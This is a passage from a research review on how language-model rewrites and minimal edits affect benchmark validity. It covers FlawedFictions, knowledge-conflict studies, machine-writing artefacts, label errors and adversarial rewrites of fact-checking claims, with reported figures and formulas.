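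The newest results on FlawedFictions come from small models trained for the task. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a random 70% of the short items, then tested it on another 15%, about 62 stories. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 89%. A variant also rewarded for brevity reached 94%, with answers only six tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

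### Can a model tell from the style?

Surprisingly, a small model that writes out no reasoning did much better than the English students on a task that seems to require comparing distant parts of a story. The model may have become very good at such comparisons, or it may have learned to detect some other difference between the flawed stories and the sound ones.

Every flawed story contains sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, while the sound stories are unaltered originals, most of them old. The difference in style is sometimes easy to see. One story describes a recluse in Vermont, "Old Man Eckert", in dry, formal prose, but after he disappears, the altered version says that "the community was abuzz", with people "chiming in with theories and concerns". In a story about Sir Launcelot, the line that creates the flaw refers to his "aloof demeanor", and an earlier clause calling his role "a testament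 to his unmatched skills" also looks like the model's work. A reader could identify both stories as flawed by their style, without noticing any contradiction.

Whole stories written by language models are fairly easy to identify. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 of them, which found that they over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots. But these are features of complete stories and may not show in a few altered lines.

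In an appendix on the choice of sound stories, Ahuja and colleagues discuss a related worry. A model may have memorised the originals during training, in which case it could label a story as sound because it recognises the text. They considered two replacements for the originals, both partly machine-written:

- the complete rewrites from step 3, before joining, which should be coherent throughout
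- flawed stories to which GPT-4o had added an explanation that resolves the contradiction

They decided against both because the labels would be too hard to verify. A person can confirm that a story is flawed by checking one proposed error, but has to look for every possible error to confirm that it is sound. The concern is reasonable, since language models do introduce errors. When several models retold the original stories in a modern setting, the best detector flagged continuity errors in 27% to 53% of the retellings, compared with 14% of the originals. Because the detector makes mistakes, only the difference between these rates is very informative.

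Ahuja and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both alternative versions of the benchmark. When the complete rewrites served as the sound stories, both models did about as well as before. Machine-written sentences now appeared under both labels, so the scores should have fallen if the models had been relying on style or on memory of the originals. This is good evidence against the style explanation for those two models.

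Scores were much lower on the stories that GPT-4o had repaired. The models may have relied on a cue after all, or a story that raises an apparent contradiction and then explains it may be harder to judge. Some of GPT-4o's explanations may also have failed, leaving stories with a real flaw labeled "sound". Nobody verified these stories, so this result doesn't show why the scores were lower.

The researchers also reply that models often call original stories flawed, especially long ones, which they would not do if they could recognise an original. This is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since almost half of the long stories it flagged were sound. The argument is less convincing for o1 on the short stories, where 96% of those it flagged were flawed. But o1 missed more than half of the flaws, so it may just have been cautious.

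Neither reply covers a model trained on the benchmark, which has hundreds of labelled examples from which to learn GPT-4-turbo's style. Gurung and colleagues used the original version of the benchmark and don't discuss style. One of their results is evidence against an easy stylistic cue, since the same kind of training raised the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3-4B, only from 33% to 60%. However, that model started well below chance, so something else may have held it back. A direct check would be to test the trained Qwen2.5-7B with the complete rewrites as the sound stories. If its accuracy stayed near 90%, style would be an unlikely explanation.

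### Flaws that a model can confirm

The automatic filter may also affect which flaws the test includes. If GPT-4o's five judgements are independent and it detects a flaw with probability *p*, the story passes with probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. A flaw that it detects 90% of the time passes 92% of the time, but one that it detects 50% of the time passes only 19% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the real contradictions that GPT-4o detects only about half the time, along with the false ones it is meant to remove.

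Ahuja and colleagues answer that judging marked lines is much simpler than finding the flaw in an unmarked story, where a reader may have to compare any sentence with any other. Their results support this. GPT-4o had confirmed every flaw in the short set but found only 51% of them when it read the stories without the marks. So the filter doesn't limit the test to flaws a model can easily find.

The filter limits the test to flaws that GPT-4o can recognize when shown them. A contradiction that depends on unusual knowledge or a long chain of inference might never reach the human checkers. Nobody knows how many real flaws the filter removed, because people saw only the stories that passed. They also saw GPT-4o's explanation of each error, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, though they still rejected about 30%. Having people check a random sample of the discarded stories,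 without the model's explanations, would help estimate what the test leaves out.

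## Whether a one-fact edit gives itself away

Readers have reason to distrust a fact that clashes with the rest of a text. If language models respond the same way, tests that use minimal edits could overstate how much models rely on what they learned in training, because a model might ignore a fact that clashes with the surrounding text but use the same fact in a text that fits it. Researchers have studied this by giving models passages that contradict what they learned in training, then asking a question to see whether the answer comes from the passage or from training.

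### Swapping a name throughout a passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It replaces every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage, usually with something of the same type. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in 1917, and the program changes Germany to Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany", although the edit had made "Taiwan" the correct answer.

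The program leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, whether or not it suits the new name. In one passage, Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven and is called the keeper of the "keys to the kingdom". After a swap, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates and keeps the keys. People who graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind judged the new name grammatical in 84% of the randomly swapped passages, compared with 98% for the original names. But Mary Quant's name is grammatical even though the passage no longer makes sense, so the 84% doesn't measure how many swapped passages made sense.

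To measure how far a model relies on memory, Longpre and colleagues introduced the memorisation ratio:

*M* = *f*ₘ / (*f*ₘ + *f*꜀)

Here *f*ₘ is how often the model gives its memorized answer, and *f*꜀ is how often it gives the answer in the altered passage. The ratio ranges from 0% for a model that always follows the passage to 100% for one that always answers from memory. It excludes any other answer, including "uncertain".

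Their main model was T5, an early language model that they had trained further to answer questions from passages. On questions it had answered correctly with the original passage, it rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It went back to the old answer in up to 20% of cases after training on one dataset and up to 75% after training on another. It also tended to be less confident with the edited passage than with the original, as it was 74% of the time on questions from its training data. The model may have detected a flaw in the edited passage, but a flawless passage that contradicted its memory might have had the same effect.

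Models don't always fall back on memory when an answer is swapped. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi swapped the answer in every passage retrieved for a question, and their models seldom relied on memory if the search component worked well. Longpre and colleagues had also found that the quality of retrieval during training made a difference. If many of the passages a model trains on don't contain the answer, it probably learns to ignore passages, and it would then ignore a swapped passage however fluent the text was.

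### Passages written for the false answer

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps made models look stubborn. They argued that editing single words produces incoherent passages, which a model may easily detect and distrust. So they compared swapped passages with passages ChatGPT wrote from scratch.

The researchers first asked each model a question without a passage and had it explain its answer. They then replaced that answer with another entity of the same kind if the model had been right, or with the true answer if it had been wrong. ChatGPT then made up a passage supporting the new answer.

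Two filters removed unsuitable items. The first kept an item only if an entailment model judged that the explanation supported the model's answer and that ChatGPT's passage supported the new one. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found 99% correct. The second kept an item only if the model under test gave the same answer again when it received its own explanation as a passage, since otherwise the explanation might not have reflected anything the model had reliably learned. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works. After filtering, about 7,900 of them were left for ChatGPT and 9,500 for GPT-4.

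The researchers made the swapped passages by replacing the correct answer in the model's own explanation with a random one of the same type. One of these passages calls London the capital of the USA and then lists the Washington Monument among its landmarks. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", even though its instructions were to rely on the passage.

Models tended to keep their own answer when one fact in the passage had been swapped, but mostly accepted the new answer when ChatGPT had written the passage. This is better evidence than comparing Longpre and colleagues' models with later ones, because the same models were tested on both kinds of passage.

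Models also readily accepted a new answer when they had two written passages against their own and none for it. On PopQA, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM2. For five models with downloadable weights, it was between 1.7% and 4.6%. All of them chose "uncertain" less than 2% of the time, so they were accepting the new answer.

However, the new answer was sometimes true. GPT-4 got 49% of the PopQA questions wrong before any filtering, and for those questions the "contradicting" passage supported the correct answer. Some of this receptiveness was therefore a matter of models replacing a wrong answer with the right one.

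### Coherence or stronger evidence

Xie and colleagues suggest that models accepted the written passages because they were coherent. But ChatGPT also invented evidence for the new answer. Its passage naming Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France cites the French government's official website and mentions a royal palace and the seat of government. A swap adds no such evidence. The written passages were both more coherent and better supported, so the comparison can't show which quality persuaded the models.

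Some swaps leave the passage coherent. ChatGPT's explanation for Paris was that it had a central location and had been a royal centre since medieval times. Replacing "Paris" with "Néma" makes the explanation false, but no sentence in it contradicts another. Even the London passage doesn't strictly contradict itself, since a capital called London could have a monument to Washington. It conflicts with information the model has about the monument, whereas "three days early" in the parcel report conflicts with dates in the report itself.

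The monument is evidence for Washington, so it might affect the answer even if the model never detects the edit. Xie and colleagues found that a model is much more likely to keep its own answer when some of the evidence supports it. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 65.4% when one passage supported its answer and one contradicted it, compared with 8.9% when both contradicted it. A leftover detail is much weaker evidence than a whole passage, but it could work in the same way.

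Another of their experiments shows that coherence isn't enough. ChatGPT read its own explanation alongside a written passage for a different answer, and chose the different answer 56.7% of the time. When the researchers cut the written passage down to a bare statement of that answer, the figure fell to 18.8%. A bare statement leaves no room for a clash, yet ChatGPT usually rejected it. (It still had its full explanation to set against the statement, which a model reading a single passage would not.)

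To separate the two effects, a researcher could vary the leftover detail and the invented support independently. These four versions of the London passage are invented:

| | Detail that fits the old answer | Neutral detail |
|---|---|---|
| No source | London is the US capital. The Washington Monument stands there. | London is the US capital. A tall monument stands there. |
| Official source | The government's website lists London as the US capital. The Washington Monument stands there. | The government's website lists London as the US capital. A tall monument stands there. |

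The memorisation ratio should be lower in the right-hand column if models reject swaps because of the clash, and lower in the bottom row if they reject them because the evidence is weak. Xie and colleagues in effect compared the top-left version with the bottom-right one. A real experiment would need many such passages, with neutral filler in the top row to keep the lengths equal.

### Experiments since 2023

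Later studies support the finding that models often accept a well-written passage that contradicts their own memory, but give less support to the idea that swaps fail because they are incoherent.

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 write false passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. All 12 models they tested had a memorisation ratio below 50% when the false passage was the only one. The ratio rose above 50% when the models also had a passage that agreed with their memory, much as Xie and colleagues had found. Su and colleagues didn't test swapped passages.

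The memorisation ratio was lowest when the passage gave a familiar name to a different person. In one example, Anne Hathaway is a science fiction writer who wins a Hugo Award. A model can use this passage without overriding what it learned about the actress, because the passage removes the conflict, as the extended deadline did in the parcel report. So a low ratio doesn't always mean that a model has overridden what it memorised.

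Li, Zhou and colleagues came closer to separating coherence from support in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*. They gave six models short passages supporting a false answer. Some passages only stated the answer, and others repeated the statement, reworded it or added invented details. All the passages were coherent, so any difference in how the models responded to them must have another cause. The table shows how GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 responded on Natural Questions, a dataset that mostly covers well-known subjects. The remaining answers were "uncertain".

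| Passage | GPT-4, own answer | GPT-4, false answer | Claude 3.5, own answer | Claude 3.5, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain statement | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 56.4% |
| The same statement three times | 17.3% | 80.9% | 0.3% | 88.2% |
| The statement and two rewordings | 11.3% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 93.1% |
| Three sentences with added details | 39.9% | 58.6% | 3.7% | 71.3% |

(The last row covers slightly fewer questions, for which GPT-4 kept its own answer 48.8% of the time after one plain statement.)

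GPT-4 rejected plain, coherent statements half the time, which suggests that coherence is not the main factor in whether models accept a claim. Adding details raised the acceptance rate somewhat, and repeating the claim raised it far more, although repetition gives a reader no new reason to believe it.

Whether a model keeps its own answer also depends on how well it has learned the fact. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, GPT-4 kept its own answer after only 13.3% of the plain statements. Li and colleagues also asked the models each question in seven wordings and found that a model was more likely to keep its own answer if it had answered consistently. Xie and colleagues' low figures may therefore be partly due to their choice of questions.

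The memorisation ratio leaves out "uncertain" answers, so it can overstate how much a model trusts a passage. After one plain statement, Claude 3.5 kept its own answer 2.0% of the time and accepted the false one 56.4% of the time. This gives a ratio of about 3.4%, which suggests near-total trust, even though the model answered "uncertain" to more than 40% of the questions.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with passages that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that agreed, 33.7% with plausible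 contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones.

An absurd passage influenced GPT-5.2 less than a sensible one did. But when told to answer only from the passage, as most tests built on edited texts require, the models showed no strong preference for plausible passages. They still made more mistakes when a passage contradicted them. GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with it.

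Sun and colleagues also added explanations to some plausible passages and repeated others until they were as long as the explained ones. Both changes made models rely more on the passage. When the task was to follow the passage, repetition worked about as well as explanation or better, as it had for Li and colleagues. A model may therefore follow a written passage partly because the passage states the false answer several times in different words. The Néma passage, for example, calls the town the capital twice, then describes it as the seat of government.

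However, an implausible story, such as one about a dance party on Phobos, can be coherent from beginning to end, so these results don't show how a model would respond to a plausible fact that clashes with the text around it.

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) present the evidence most at odds with Xie and colleagues' account in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 write encyclopedia-style passages about facts from the MULAN dataset, then swapped the answer in each passage for a similar one. Three older models with about seven billion parameters each answered questions from both the original and the swapped passages. For facts with a single, permanent answer, Llama 2 averaged 97.8% across the two kinds of passage.

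Even if the model made no mistakes on the original passages, it must have given the swapped answer for at least 95.6% of the edited ones (2 × 97.8 − 100). Without a passage, it answered correctly for 56.2% of these facts. Even if all its failures to follow the swap were on those facts, it still followed the swap for about 92% of them. The scoring was lenient, since an answer only had to share enough wording with the expected one, but a model that generally rejected swapped facts could hardly have scored this well.

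Results were lower for the other models and for other kinds of facts, and lower still on DYNAMICQA, a dataset whose swapped passages come from Wikipedia. Llama 2 averaged 84.8% there on facts classed as unchanging and 66.0% on those classed as changing over time.

Two differences may explain why these swaps worked better than the earlier ones. Dey and colleagues chose a similar replacement, while Xie and colleagues chose a random one, and a similar name probably clashes less with its surroundings. Dey and colleagues also had models answer in their own words, whereas Xie and colleagues listed the remembered answer among the options, which may have reminded a model of it.

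A swap can evidently be detected, but detection seems to depend on the replacement, the passage and the instructions. None of these studies measured the effect of the clash itself, because none varied it while holding the supporting evidence constant.

### Traces of machine writing

A fluent rewrite can remove the clash, but it may leave other signs, such as a closer match to the question. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) compared passages written by a language model with passages retrieved from outside sources. When the two disagreed, models strongly favoured the machine-written one, even if it was wrong and the retrieved one was right. The machine-written passages tended to resemble the question more closely, and they were complete, whereas the retrieved ones had often lost part of their context when a program cut documents into pieces. Agreement with the model's memory was not the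 main reason for the preference.

Something similar could happen in the parcel report if "three days early" were changed to "three days late", since "late" also appears in the question.

This preference is unlikely to explain Xie and colleagues' result, because their swapped passages were machine-written too. It is a bigger concern for Sun and colleagues, who took their plausible passages from existing datasets but had GPT-4o write the implausible ones, so the two sets differ in authorship as well as plausibility. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that edited items can contain artefacts, and that a model may score too well on text written by a similar model.

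Traces of machine writing do the most damage when they appear under only one label. In FlawedFictions, for example, the stories without flaws are unedited originals, so any sign of machine writing indicates a flaw. The same thing can happen in a question-answering test if every machine-written passage contradicts common knowledge. After enough examples, a model could learn to reject its remembered answer whenever the prose looked machine-written.

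One remedy is to have the same model rewrite the unaltered items too. Su and colleagues did something similar by using Llama 3 to write passages for both true and false claims. But a model asked only to reword an unaltered item might change just a few words, while an item with a new fact needs several repairs. A better control is to change a fact without changing the label, so that the rewrite needs similar repairs. In the parcel report, the test maker could move the delivery from 4 March to 3 March and ask for the same kind of rewrite. "Three days early" should become "four days early", and the answer to whether the parcel was late would still be "no".

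Rewriting both kinds of item stops machine authorship from predicting the label, but subtler differences may remain. For instance, a language model might extend the deadline only when the parcel would otherwise be late, so any mention of an extension would predict the label "yes". To look for such cues, a test maker could remove the dates and the statements that depend on them, then train a simple classifier to guess the label from the remaining text. If the classifier did better than chance on new items, that text would still contain cues to the label.

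Rewriting the unaltered items also has drawbacks, because someone has to check the labels of the rewritten controls and the test no longer contains any text exactly as a person wrote it. It takes less work to keep the originals and tell the model to imitate them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes a prompt for false evidence with the same number of statements as the original and the same style, tone and complexity. The prompt also rules out simple negation with "not", which would be easy to spot. But it requires every statement to have a different sentence structure, which could become another cue unless the originals are equally varied.

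*COFFEQA* (2026), which generates training data, limits the rewriting instead. It prompts a model to replace only the answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, and to add no explanations. This would change "he" to "she" where needed without introducing an official website or much new prose. But the Washington Monument isn't a grammatical reference to Washington D.C., so a model that followed the prompt exactly would leave the monument in the passage about London.

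## How often a rewrite changes the correct answer

If a rewrite changes the correct answer and the test maker doesn't notice, the item keeps a wrong label. Even a modest share of wrong labels can make a good model look poor. Take a test with two possible answers, where *a* is the share of items that a model answers correctly and *e* is the share with a wrong label. The model gets a point when its answer and the label are both correct. It also gets a point when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If wrong labels are as common among the items the model answers correctly as among the rest, its measured accuracy is

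*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 30% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is (0.95 × 0.70) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.68. A perfect model would score 70%. A 30% error rate is plausible for unchecked items, since human readers rejected about that share of the flawed stories that had passed FlawedFictions' automatic filter.

Wrong labels also make models harder to tell apart, because they multiply any difference in accuracy by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 30% wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 68% and 64%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, establishing that four-point gap would take about 16 times as many items as establishing the original ten-point gap.

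A test maker who knows *e*, the share of wrong labels, can calculate the true accuracy from the measured score *m* as (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), but a small change in *e* changes the result a lot. A score of 68% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 30% of the labels are wrong, and 86% if 25% are. By checking 200 items by hand, a test maker could estimate a 30% rate only to within about six percentage points either way.

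Some rewrites don't reverse the correct answer but leave a text that no longer settles the question. A more general formula in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) allows for this:

*m* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ep*

Here *p* is the chance that the model's answer is marked correct on an item with a wrong label. If every wrong label is the reverse of the correct answer, *p* is 5% for a model with 95% accuracy, and the score is again 68%. If the text doesn't settle the question, the model has to guess and matches the label about half the time, which gives a score of 81.5%. So the effect on the score depends on whether rewrites reverse the answer or leave it unclear, as well as on how often they change the meaning.

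### False claims that stop being false

Some of the clearest measurements of changed meaning come from research on fact-checking programs, because it is easy to state what a rewrite must preserve. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 400 false claims from FEVER, a collection of short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. They had GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B rewrite each claim once in each of five styles, which made 4,000 rewrites. The rewrites were meant to fool a checker, a model that judges whether the evidence refutes a claim. The evidence stayed the same.

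The five styles differ in what they do to the meaning:

- informal wording changes the vocabulary and tone
- a complex sentence surrounds the claim with further statements, dates or ambiguous names
- mixed facts blend the claim with people or events from elsewhere
- removed detail drops or weakens something the claim depends on
- added detail attaches a plausible extra that the evidence doesn't confirm

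One checker was built on Gemma-7B and the other on BERT. Cen and colleagues tested each checker only on claims it had correctly classified as false before the rewrite, 375 for Gemma and 331 for BERT. They first counted a rewrite as successful if the checker no longer classified the claim as false. They then counted only the successes that still made the original false claim, according to an automatic check that agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time. The table gives both counts as percentages.

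| Style | Rewriter | Fooled Gemma | Fooled Gemma, claim intact | Fooled BERT | Fooled BERT, claim intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.07 | 2.40 | 12.69 | 10.27 |
| Informal wording | Mistral-7B | 40.53 | 4.80 | 25.68 | 9.67 |
| Complex sentence | GPT-4.1 | 8.00 | 7.47 | 57.10 | 51.66 |
| Complex sentence | Mistral-7B | 68.27 | 8.80 | 90.03 | 15.11 |
| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.53 | 8.27 | 31.12 | 13.29 |
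| Mixed facts | Mistral-7B | 37.07 | 4.27 | 58.61 | 14.20 |
| Removed detail | GPT-4.1 | 41.07 | 2.13 | 25.08 | 1.51 |
| Removed detail | Mistral-7B | 78.40 | 0.27 | 49.85 | 0.00 |
| Added detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| Added detail | Mistral-7B | 41.87 | 6.67 | 38.97 | 12.69 |

The largest fall is from 78.40% to 0.27%, or from 294 rewrites to one. This is partly by design, because a claim is usually no longer false once the detail that made it false is removed. But Mistral-7B also lost most of its successes in the styles that were only supposed to change the tone or add something.

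GPT-4.1 kept the claim much more reliably when it wrote complex sentences. In that style, its success rate against the BERT checker fell just from 57.10% to 51.66% when only rewrites that kept the claim counted as successes. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 90.03% to 15.11%, so counting invalid rewrites as successes can reverse a comparison between two attackers.

Across all styles and both checkers, 642 of the 2,644 successes (24%) kept the false claim. The share was 49% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for Mistral-7B.

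One false claim is "Danger UXB is a desk". The evidence states that *Danger UXB* is a British television series from 1979. GPT-4.1's removed-detail version was "Danger UXB is a television series", which is true. The checker was right not to call it false, but the usual way of counting treats this as a successful attack. The parcel report with the extended deadline has the same problem.

A rewrite can also weaken a claim without correcting it. GPT-4.1's informal version described *Danger UXB* as "a piece of furniture", which is still false but less specific than the original. Of the successes that failed the automatic check, 93% lost or weakened a detail and 60% replaced the false claim with one the evidence supports, so at least half did both.

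These figures cover only the rewrites that fooled a checker, so they overstate how often rewriting changes the meaning. Among 400 rewrites sampled evenly across the two models and five styles, regardless of whether they fooled a checker, 52.5% passed the automatic check. The difference is partly because Mistral-7B and the removed-detail style produced so many of the successful rewrites. Selecting only successful rewrites probably contributes too, because making a false claim true is an easy way to stop a checker from labeling it false. Selection also contributed when crowd workers edited film reviews to fool a model.

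### Why similarity and fluency scores miss the change

Researchers often screen rewrites with automatic scores. A similarity score compares the meanings of two sentences numerically, and a fluency score measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. In tests by Cen and colleagues, filtering by either score barely lowered the rate at which rewrites fooled a model. GPT-4.1's removed-detail rewrites fooled the Gemma checker 41.07% of the time. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.65 lowered this to 40.27%, while requiring the rewrite to keep the original claim lowered it to 2.13%. A fluency filter lowered the success rate of Mistral-7B's complex sentences against BERT from 90.03% to 89.43%.

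The similarity score depends on the whole sentence, so it can stay high when a rewrite changes a year or drops a qualifying word. Adding material can lower the score more, even if the original claim is still there. Among the rewrites that fooled BERT, GPT-4.1's removed-detail versions had an average similarity of 0.84 to the originals, but only 6% kept the claim. Its complex sentences averaged 0.80, and about 90% kept it. A fluency score is even less useful for detecting a changed claim, because a film "made in 2007" is as natural a phrase as one "made in 2010".

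Inserting a word can also change the correct answer. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, give examples of edits that add a distracting word to a film review and are meant to preserve its verdict. In one, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence is grammatical and close to the old one, but few readers would still call it positive.

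### Repairing the invalid rewrites

Cen and colleagues also tried to repair 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a checker. They told GPT-4.1 what was wrong with each and had it restore the original claim with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the automatic check, but only 9 still fooled the checker. In most of the other 31, the checker had probably been responding to the changed meaning, and it answered correctly after the repair. Test makers who select hard items before repairing them should expect many to become easy.

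This was a small trial, and it used the automatic check to determine what counted as repaired. Both rewriting models are also old, so newer ones may keep the meaning more often.

### Rewrites that leave the answer open

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite true and false claims in 23 persuasive styles without changing the facts. An annotator then judged a random sample of 30 rewrites in each style against the evidence, without seeing the original claim. The sample was drawn from all the rewrites, including those that had not fooled a fact-checking system.

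Whether the original label stayed correct depended heavily on the style of the rewrite. It stayed correct for 97% of the rewrites that used repetition but for only 7% of those that appealed to fear. Over all 690 rewrites, the figure was 73%. Only 15 rewrites (2%) reversed the answer, while 170 (25%) were so vague or subjective that the evidence no longer showed whether they were true. On a test that accepts only "true" and "false", a model could match the label on those 170 by luck, so they would lower a good model's score less than reversed answers would. Leite and colleagues dropped the eight styles that kept the label correct least often, and the other 15 kept it correct 90% of the time.

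In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written by 2021. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar.

The damage can also build up when a model edits the same text repeatedly. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions, mainly through a few severe errors. A test maker who needs several versions of a text should therefore make each one from the original, not from the previous rewrite.

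### Dependent statements that a rewrite misses

A rewrite can also go wrong by changing too little. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measures how often language models update the statements that depend on a changed fact. Each of its 122 items pairs an artificial research paper with an instruction to change one fact.

A program generated each paper from a fact graph, a record of which facts follow from others and which sentences depend on each fact. A language model then reworded the sentences to sound more natural. Kruthof could tell from the graph which sentences a change should affect. In an ordinary paper, somebody would have to find them by reading and might miss some.

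In one of the papers, the number of documents in a dataset changes from 215 to 80. The graph links this number to a description of the dataset's size, so "medium-scale" has to become "small-scale" as well. Other sentences depend on the same fact in less obvious ways:

| How the sentence depends on the fact | Example |
|---|---|
| It repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" |
| It uses the standard description | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" |
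| It uses a known paraphrase of the description | "of intermediate scope" |
| It describes the size freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" |

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five editors Kruthof compared, updated all 1,239 sentences that repeated a changed number and 225 of the 226 that used a standard description. But it updated only 70.5% of the paraphrases and free descriptions, and the weakest editor updated 14.8%. The scoring gave no credit for correctly deleting something that no longer applied. Counting those deletions would raise the best result to about 74%.

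Most of the failures were sentences the model hadn't changed. Even after one dataset grew from 90 documents to 195, the paper still included a caveat that its findings might not hold beyond "a focused handful of items".

The texts contained an average of 3.78 of these less obvious statements. If a model updated each one independently with a probability of 70.5%, it would have about a 27% chance of updating all of them (0.705^3.78). The real share of fully updated texts could be much higher or lower, because the 136 misses could have been concentrated in a few of the 122 texts or spread out so that every text had at least one.

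A missed statement doesn't always make the label wrong. If the question is how many documents the dataset has, "80" is still the natural answer, even though the text contradicts itself, as it might after a minimal edit. If the question is whether the dataset is small, a reader could give either answer. If the rewrite is meant to serve as a coherent text in a test of contradiction detection, a single missed statement makes its label, "sound", incorrect. In the illustration, that would happen in nearly three-quarters of the texts.

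Having the model plan its changes first made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. With a plan, it missed 74 of the 192 free descriptions that it had updated without one. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. Kruthof suggests that the plans may have left out some of the sentences, or that planning made the models too cautious, but didn't test either explanation.

A separate map of the dependencies seems to work better than a plan the model makes for itself. In *LEDGER* (2026), by Wang, Garg and colleagues, six models averaged 56.6% for consistency when they received the whole document with each editing request. The average rose to 76.5% when a program first mapped the links between parts and gave the model only those connected with the edit. But the score covered cross-references, terminology and section numbering, which a program can check, and a phrase such as "neither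 tiny nor sprawling" is harder to connect with a number.

The papers in EditPropBench are artificial, and a language model judged most of the less obvious updates. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 64 items. There is some evidence that real papers also contain descriptions that depend on a number. An automatic classifier found them in 74 of 199 recent papers (37%) about language-model benchmarks and datasets.

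### Edits that are too large and still miss the label

Earlier models had trouble both limiting their edits and producing the intended label. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) had six models edit film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs to change their labels. They compared the results with human edits, including film reviews revised by Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers and by Gardner and colleagues' experts.

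The models wrote about as fluently as people did, but most of the models changed more of the text. Nguyen and colleagues measured the size of an edit by dividing the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced by the length of the original. On film reviews, the average was 0.14 for crowd workers, 0.29 for GPT-4 and 1.06 for Mistral-7B, so Mistral-7B made more changes, on average, than the review had words.

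Extensive edits usually reversed the sentiment of a film review. According to a trained classifier, GPT-4 succeeded in 94% of cases and the crowd workers in 86%. But some edits left contradictions. One model, asked to make a negative review positive, changed "pure trash" to "pure beauty" but left "it's terrible" in the sentence before.

SNLI was harder because the label depends on the relation between two sentences. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the intended label after an edit to one of the sentences.

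| Editor | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 44% |

The classifier makes mistakes too. It gave a different label to many of the human edits, even though other workers had voted on their labels. The human scores are therefore a better standard of comparison than 100%. By that standard, GPT-4 did about as well as people on the first sentence and clearly worse on the second, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B were well behind on both.

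The same models did not reliably catch wrong labels. When Nguyen and colleagues deliberately attached wrong labels to the human SNLI edits, GPT-4 accepted about 40% of them and GPT-3.5 about 95%. GPT-4 accepted only 1% of the wrong labels on film reviews, so its tendency to agree was mainly a problem on SNLI, the harder task.

Later experiments found that models often miss the intended result when they have to keep an edit small. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to alter an input so that their own answer would change. On a dataset about people's incomes, they succeeded 97% of the time when they could make any change, but only 36% when they had to make the smallest change that would work. OpenAI's o3 did only slightly better than average, at around 40%. Repeated attempts can help. *iFlip* (2026) gave models feedback over several rounds and did better than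 three earlier methods at balancing the goals of changing a classifier's prediction and keeping the edit small.

### Where the wrong labels collect

Some carefully built tests have much lower error rates. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini edited papers to make their reasoning unsound. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits had this effect, although only 79.4% were minimal.

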